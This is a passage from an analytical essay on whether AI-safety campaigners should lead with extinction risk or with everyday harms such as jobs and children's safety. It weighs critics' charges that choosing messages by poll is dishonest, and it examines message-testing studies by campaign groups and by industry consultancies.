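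A randomised trial could isolate the effect of the message. The same advisers would give two briefings of equal length, one opening with extinction and the other with harm to children or jobs, and end both with the same request. The organisers would assign each lawmaker to a briefing before sending invitations and count everyone who refused to meet, since one subject may attract more people than the other. To reliably tell a signing rate of 50% from one of 35%, each group would need about 170 lawmakers who attended. The total of about 340 is more than the 279 ControlAI had briefed across all countries by March 2026. But the United States has over 7,000 state legislators, and ControlAI hopes to expand its work with them.

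ControlAI's main claim is about what supporters will do later, so counting signatures wouldn't be enough to test it. Six months after the briefings, the organisers could offer everyone who had signed a choice between a ban on superintelligence and a popular package of safety rules. If those who had heard about children or jobs chose the package while those who had heard about extinction chose the ban, ControlAI would have good evidence for its approach, even if the extinction message had recruited fewer people. If both groups chose alike, the message that recruited more people would be the better one. The same design would work for the public if the organisers ran advertisements in randomly chosen towns and counted calls to lawmakers. ControlAI could include this comparison in its planned advertising tests, but its staff would first have to stop treating an advertisement about jobs as a failure.

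## Criticisms of choosing messages by poll, and the replies

ControlAI refuses to lead with jobs or children because it expects such campaigns to lead to the wrong laws. Other critics think choosing messages by poll is dishonest. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and invests in AI start-ups, makes this argument in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he strongly disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI", and to the lobbyists, politicians and companies that spread those messages for their own benefit.

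Ng cited Social Change Lab's British trial, in which arguments about extinction came last. He warned readers to expect many arguments about warfare and the environment, which had done better. He accepted that these subjects, along with jobs and children's welfare, deserve serious attention, but he objected that campaigners take them up because they work and then tell only one side.

### Sincerity

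Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has criticised message testing since 2023. In two articles that year, she argued that the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory used surveys to find the stories that best convinced people AI would wipe out humanity, matched messages to people's age, gender and politics, and then pressed governments for severe restrictions. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises both articles. The podcast host Andrew Keen, who had her on his show, wasn't sure how far outsiders should trust her analysis but conceded that it wasn't "entirely absurd".

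Both critics have their own positions on AI policy. Ng supports federal preemption of state AI laws. Weiss-Blatt co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) with staff from the Abundance Institute and R Street, two think tanks that favour light regulation. Ng also says he learned of the British trial from her blog, so the two did not find the problem independently.

Ng and Weiss-Blatt also object to different things. The groups that Weiss-Blatt criticised in 2023 were testing how to argue for extinction risk, which they did fear. By Ng's standard they were honest, because the belief came first and the surveys only helped with the wording. Weiss-Blatt objected to spreading the belief at all. In 2026, according to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, she wrote about the British trial as a sign that "doomers" were changing their message after the extinction message had failed. A campaign would have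 very little left to say if it tried to satisfy both critics, because Weiss-Blatt treats talk of extinction as panic and Ng treats the alternatives as opportunism.

Ng's charge is still serious, because choosing a concern by survey is different from choosing words for a concern you already have. Weiss-Blatt supplies the best evidence for it in Techdirt's *2023*. She estimates that organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI. Her figure leaves out money for problems such as job losses, privacy and bias. If people supported by the same donors now advertise about jobs, it is reasonable to ask whether they would have chosen the subject without the polling.

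In the comments on Elmore (2023), *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, a commenter called orthonormal said that campaigners gained nothing by "hiding under the banner" of moderate harms. Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, gave a good answer. Johnston replied that present and future harms have a common source, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want and nothing else, and that people with different worries can want the same law. If AI companies had to meet a list of safety criteria before releasing a model, as nuclear plants do before operating, artists worried about copyright and people worried about extinction could both support the list, in what Johnston saw as a partnership.

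Someone who fears extinction can also be sincerely angry about a chatbot that harmed a child, and a donor's priorities don't make that anger fake. This answers the charge of lying only if the campaigner would stand by the concern about children even when it stopped polling well. We can judge that from a group's record, but not from a survey. A children's organisation such as Common Sense Media therefore has less to prove than a group that took up child safety after a message test.

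Campaigners also reply that everybody tests messages. Political parties test speeches, health agencies test warnings, and the FrameWorks Institute tests AI messages for advocates who care mainly about bias and marginalised communities. Shreedhar, working with Extinction Rebellion, showed climate advertisements to 350,000 people in a test described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. People had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions and pictures of local floods did better in the live test.

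That result shows that testing is ordinary, but also why people might dislike it. The campaign learned to address people in a tone they had said they did not want. Most of us would forgive this in a flood warning but resent it in a loan advertisement, so we can't judge whether a particular use is fair just by how common the method is.

A message test also doesn't penalise false claims, as the success of the invented nerve-agent victim showed. Both critics also accuse campaigners of exaggerating environmental harm, the winner in the British trial. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, notes that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. The comparison is useful, though it doesn't cover electricity bills or noise.

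She also attacks the popular line that the United States regulates sandwiches more than AI, pointing out that consumer, employment and discrimination laws already cover AI. Those laws cover sandwich shops too, so the line makes more sense as a complaint about the lack of checks on AI before release. Nobody has shown that the line came from a message test. Campaigners can exaggerate with or without polling, but a group that polls has an extra reason to check its facts, because otherwise it will keep whichever exaggeration polls best.

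### When selection becomes concealment

Every advertisement leaves things out, but an omission becomes concealment when the campaign knows that the missing fact would change a supporter's decision. For example, a mother who signs a petition for age limits on chatbots has no reason to complain that the organiser also fears extinction, provided the organiser uses her signature to ask for age limits. She would have strong grounds to object if the organiser told lawmakers that she supports a ban on superintelligence.

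By this standard, changing the order of a message's points is harmless. Engagious recommends starting with present harms, but its script then covers catastrophe, so the audience hears the whole argument. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) television advertisements, which left out extinction, are harder to judge. A curious viewer could discover FLI's wider aims in a few minutes, but few viewers look up the sponsor of an advertisement.

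Paying other people to spread a message calls for more disclosure. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60% of their content during that time to AI's effects on society, such as automation or catastrophe. A viewer who doesn't know about the condition may think a favourite creator simply became worried about AI.

Weiss-Blatt makes a similar complaint about a 2026 documentary that presents Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, as standing between AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers. FLI had given the centre $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. The grant is good evidence of an attempt to coordinate messages, but it doesn't show that anyone tested them. Disclosing the grant on screen would have let viewers judge for themselves.

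Disclosure would address many of the criticisms of choosing messages by poll, though it would not correct false claims. A campaign could say who paid for a message and what that funder fears most, and a pollster could publish every wording it tried.

Openness also exposes researchers to criticism. Social Change Lab stated its purpose when it sought money on Manifund. Its sympathies were also public, since Waging Nonviolence (2025) carried an analysis linked to the lab that compared the AI industry with the fossil fuel industry as an opponent. Ng and Weiss-Blatt could criticise the lab because it published its trial. Engagious named no client for its dial tests and has attracted no such letter. Critics who object to secrecy should be harder on unnamed clients than on researchers who publish, or campaigns will learn to keep their tests private.

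A simple experiment would show how much the omission matters. Researchers could offer the same petition about children to two randomly assigned groups and tell only one of them that the sponsor's main worry is extinction. If both groups signed at the same rate, campaigns would have no reason to leave the fact out. If far fewer people signed in the group that was told, that would mean signers care about the sponsor's main worry, and leaving it out would be much harder to defend.

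### Whether the laws match the danger

In the 2023 exchange on Elmore's post, orthonormal also worried that a campaign about moderate harms might produce laws that protect people from those harms "but not from the actual x-risk". Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, expect everyday concerns to create demand for broader rules. By late 2026 there were enough laws and proposals to check both predictions, at least roughly.

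Several states have passed laws on extreme risks while the public was mostly hearing about other subjects, such as children's safety. Illinois followed California and New York in July 2026 with the first such law in the country to require yearly independent audits. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* treats these laws as a sign that narrow concerns can lead to broad rules. But advocates in California and New York had campaigned on catastrophe itself, so the laws show only that public attention to children's safety did not prevent action on catastrophe, not that it helped.

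Federal politics also supports the mismatch objection. Ng describes a White House proposal that would override state laws limiting AI development but leave states in control of zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI. The White House also promised to spare child-safety laws. With that promise, the plan would protect much of what campaigns about data centres and children can win, but remove many of the rules meant to prevent catastrophe. The proposal had not become law when Ng wrote, but it shows that politicians can separate the two kinds of rules if they want to.

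Companies can also address child safety separately from the risks of advanced models. After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This addressed the complaint most parents had, but didn't require anyone to test whether an advanced model could help build a weapon.

Popular concerns have done more to defend broad rules than to create them, as when child-safety groups joined the fight against the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* similarly attributes the survival of Britain's Online Safety Act to public support for child safety. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the act, and Reform UK calls it censorship, but Parliament rejected repeal and the government has tightened it. If an AI law on children also created a regulator with general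 powers, the same support might protect that regulator from abolition.

The post's other main precedent, California's privacy law, is less encouraging. California passed it in a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot, and some twenty states later copied it, but the copies were still about privacy. Campaigners who want a law about children to become a law about catastrophe need it to spread to new subjects, which is much rarer in the examples the post gives.

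Ng has the opposite fear, that alarm about everyday harms will hold back AI far too much. He compares it with fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to more air pollution and millions of early deaths. He and orthonormal could both be right about data centres, since a town that blocks one may delay useful services without making anybody test a model.

Leading with extinction does not guarantee suitable laws either. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the 2023 extinction warning and, in the same speech, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that works on the present harms of algorithms, has its own reasons to dislike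 talk of extinction. It also wrongly says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the warning, which was a Center for AI Safety statement that they signed. The events show that a politician can accept the warning without accepting binding rules, though they don't prove that one caused the other.

A campaign's demand may therefore matter more than the issue it opens with. Broad demands are popular when pollsters ask about them directly. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. A campaign that opens with child safety could still ask for compulsory testing of every advanced model. If it asks only for age limits, it may win nothing broader.

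### Polarisation and lost trust

Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports an April 2025 survey in which 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten humanity's future, with Republicans and Democrats similarly worried. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that the issue could become partisan, as climate change did in the United States, if one party adopts it and the other turns against it.

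Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when politicians start talking about AI. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned each person to read nothing or one of three short statements by a fictitious politician:

- The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI.
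- The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

People had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and offered everyone a choice of three Change.org petitions that matched the statements. In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the other groups differed from this one.

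| Statement | Readers | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2,773 | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | 2,691 | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | 2,650 | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is broader than the result. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, the closest to what a safety campaign might say about jobs, did not. With groups of this size, a change of more than about two and a half points would normally have been significant, so the pessimistic statement probably had little effect in either direction. This is discouraging for campaigners who hope that warnings about jobs will mobilize people.

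The experiment also weakens the idea that such warnings create demand for particular rules. People who read the pessimistic statement were more likely to want politicians to act, but support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies rose by similar, small amounts after all three statements. When Battiston and colleagues followed up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

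Willingness to sign also overstated how many people signed. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. The researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements people had read, so the table compares only stated intentions.

Campaigns that attack companies or parties can't learn much from this study about the risk of a backlash, because its fictitious politician had no party and blamed no company. The researchers used "polarisation" to mean the balance between optimistic and pessimistic petitions, not hostility between left and right. The statements moved people towards the middle on that measure, and the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. A fair test of backlash would compare a message that names a real party or company with a version that doesn't.

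The cross-party appeal of the British message about technology billionaires suggests that attacking companies may be safer than attacking parties. AI companies also have few loyal supporters to offend, whereas attacking a party makes half the country feel that the campaign is not for them. This argument rests on general knowledge about parties, and nobody has tested it with AI messages.

Anger may lead to violence, a risk that surveys don't measure. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI reportedly expressed interest in harming employees. The group said that he had renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. Weiss-Blatt blames rhetoric that presents doom as certain. One case can't establish that. Stop AI also didn't choose its slogans by survey; they bluntly stated what its members believed.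 But the case does suggest that a sincere message can still be irresponsible.

Campaigns can also lose trust slowly, by making claims that don't hold up. Elmore's protest announcement called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe" because Meta had published their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone could remove the safety measures. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that the existing models were nowhere near dangerous enough to justify the phrase. He worried that false alarms would undermine proposals to prevent extinction five or ten years later. Johnston thought the public would hear only that Meta's AI work was bad, and that precision could wait until laws were being drafted.

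Elmore defended "unsafe" but removed a line about whether Meta's models were truly open source because readers found it confusing. This change of wording is documented, but it came from a comment thread rather than a message test.

Ngo's warning applies equally to the framings that do well in surveys. Ng says that some companies blame AI for layoffs they made because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. If a campaign repeats such claims and they turn out to be wrong, people may doubt what it says about larger dangers. Surveys taken on a single day can't measure that loss of trust. Researchers would have to survey the same people for years, as the predictions came true or failed.

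### The industry's message tests

Companies and their advisers test messages too. In *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), Teneo, a consultancy that advises businesses on communications, looked for the arguments that would make Britons support AI. It randomly divided 2,004 adults into six groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read about 150 words in favour of AI. Everyone then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

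| Argument | Support afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| AI can be developed safely and responsibly | 45% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% |

The argument about public services gained 11 points, mainly because people liked the idea of shorter waits in the National Health Service (NHS). With about 330 people in each group, the real gain could be from 3 to 19 points. The gain is probably not due to chance, even allowing for the five comparisons. But Teneo's claim that only this argument changed minds is too strong, because the argument's four-point lead over the one about everyday life could easily be due to chance.

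Teneo also calls 45% a "referendum-losing" level of support. But only 33% of that group were opposed and the rest were undecided, so AI would have won a referendum among people with a view. Everyone also answered right after reading a favourable text, without seeing a reply from the other side. The effects Battiston and colleagues measured had disappeared within about two months, so those 11 points may not last until an election.

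The critics' complaint about safety campaigns closely fits this research. When Teneo asked people to choose AI's most important drawback, 47% chose one to do with safety and security. Of those who read the promise of safe development, 63% found it believable and 60% found it relevant, but it won no extra support. A company following the test would therefore talk about hospital waiting times rather than what worries people most. Support gained that way is also support for "the increasing use of AI" in general, so, in a reversal of the mismatch objection, an industry lobbyist could quote it in an argument about data centres or lighter rules.

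Teneo compares well with Engagious on disclosure because it openly states that it wants to help its clients' businesses, and it published its method and results. Other groups have also used polls in the debate over AI policy. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, reports that 66% of Americans prefer policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% prefer policies that allow it. It advises readers, under the heading "How to use this data", that the threat of China leading in AI can soften support for restrictions. The California Chamber of Commerce had earlier promoted a slanted poll against SB 1047.

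Ng criticises AI companies for exaggerating danger to block open-source competitors, but he does not mention companies that test hopeful messages. One could defend treating companies and campaign groups differently because everyone knows a company wants to sell its product, while a campaign group asks for trust because it claims to act for the public. That is a reason to expect more disclosure from campaign groups, but it doesn't excuse a company that pays a think tank or a YouTube creator to make its case, since the audience can't see the commercial motive.

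Another possible defence is that unjustified hope does less harm than unjustified fear. Ng's nuclear example shows the harm that unjustified fear can do. But if AI is as dangerous as Hinton and Bengio believe, unjustified hope could do far more, so this defence assumes an answer to the question the two sides are arguing about. Ng says he asks whether the opponents of AI hold a consistent position or just promote whatever will sway the public at the time. A company that talks about productivity to investors and about the NHS to voters should answer the same question.
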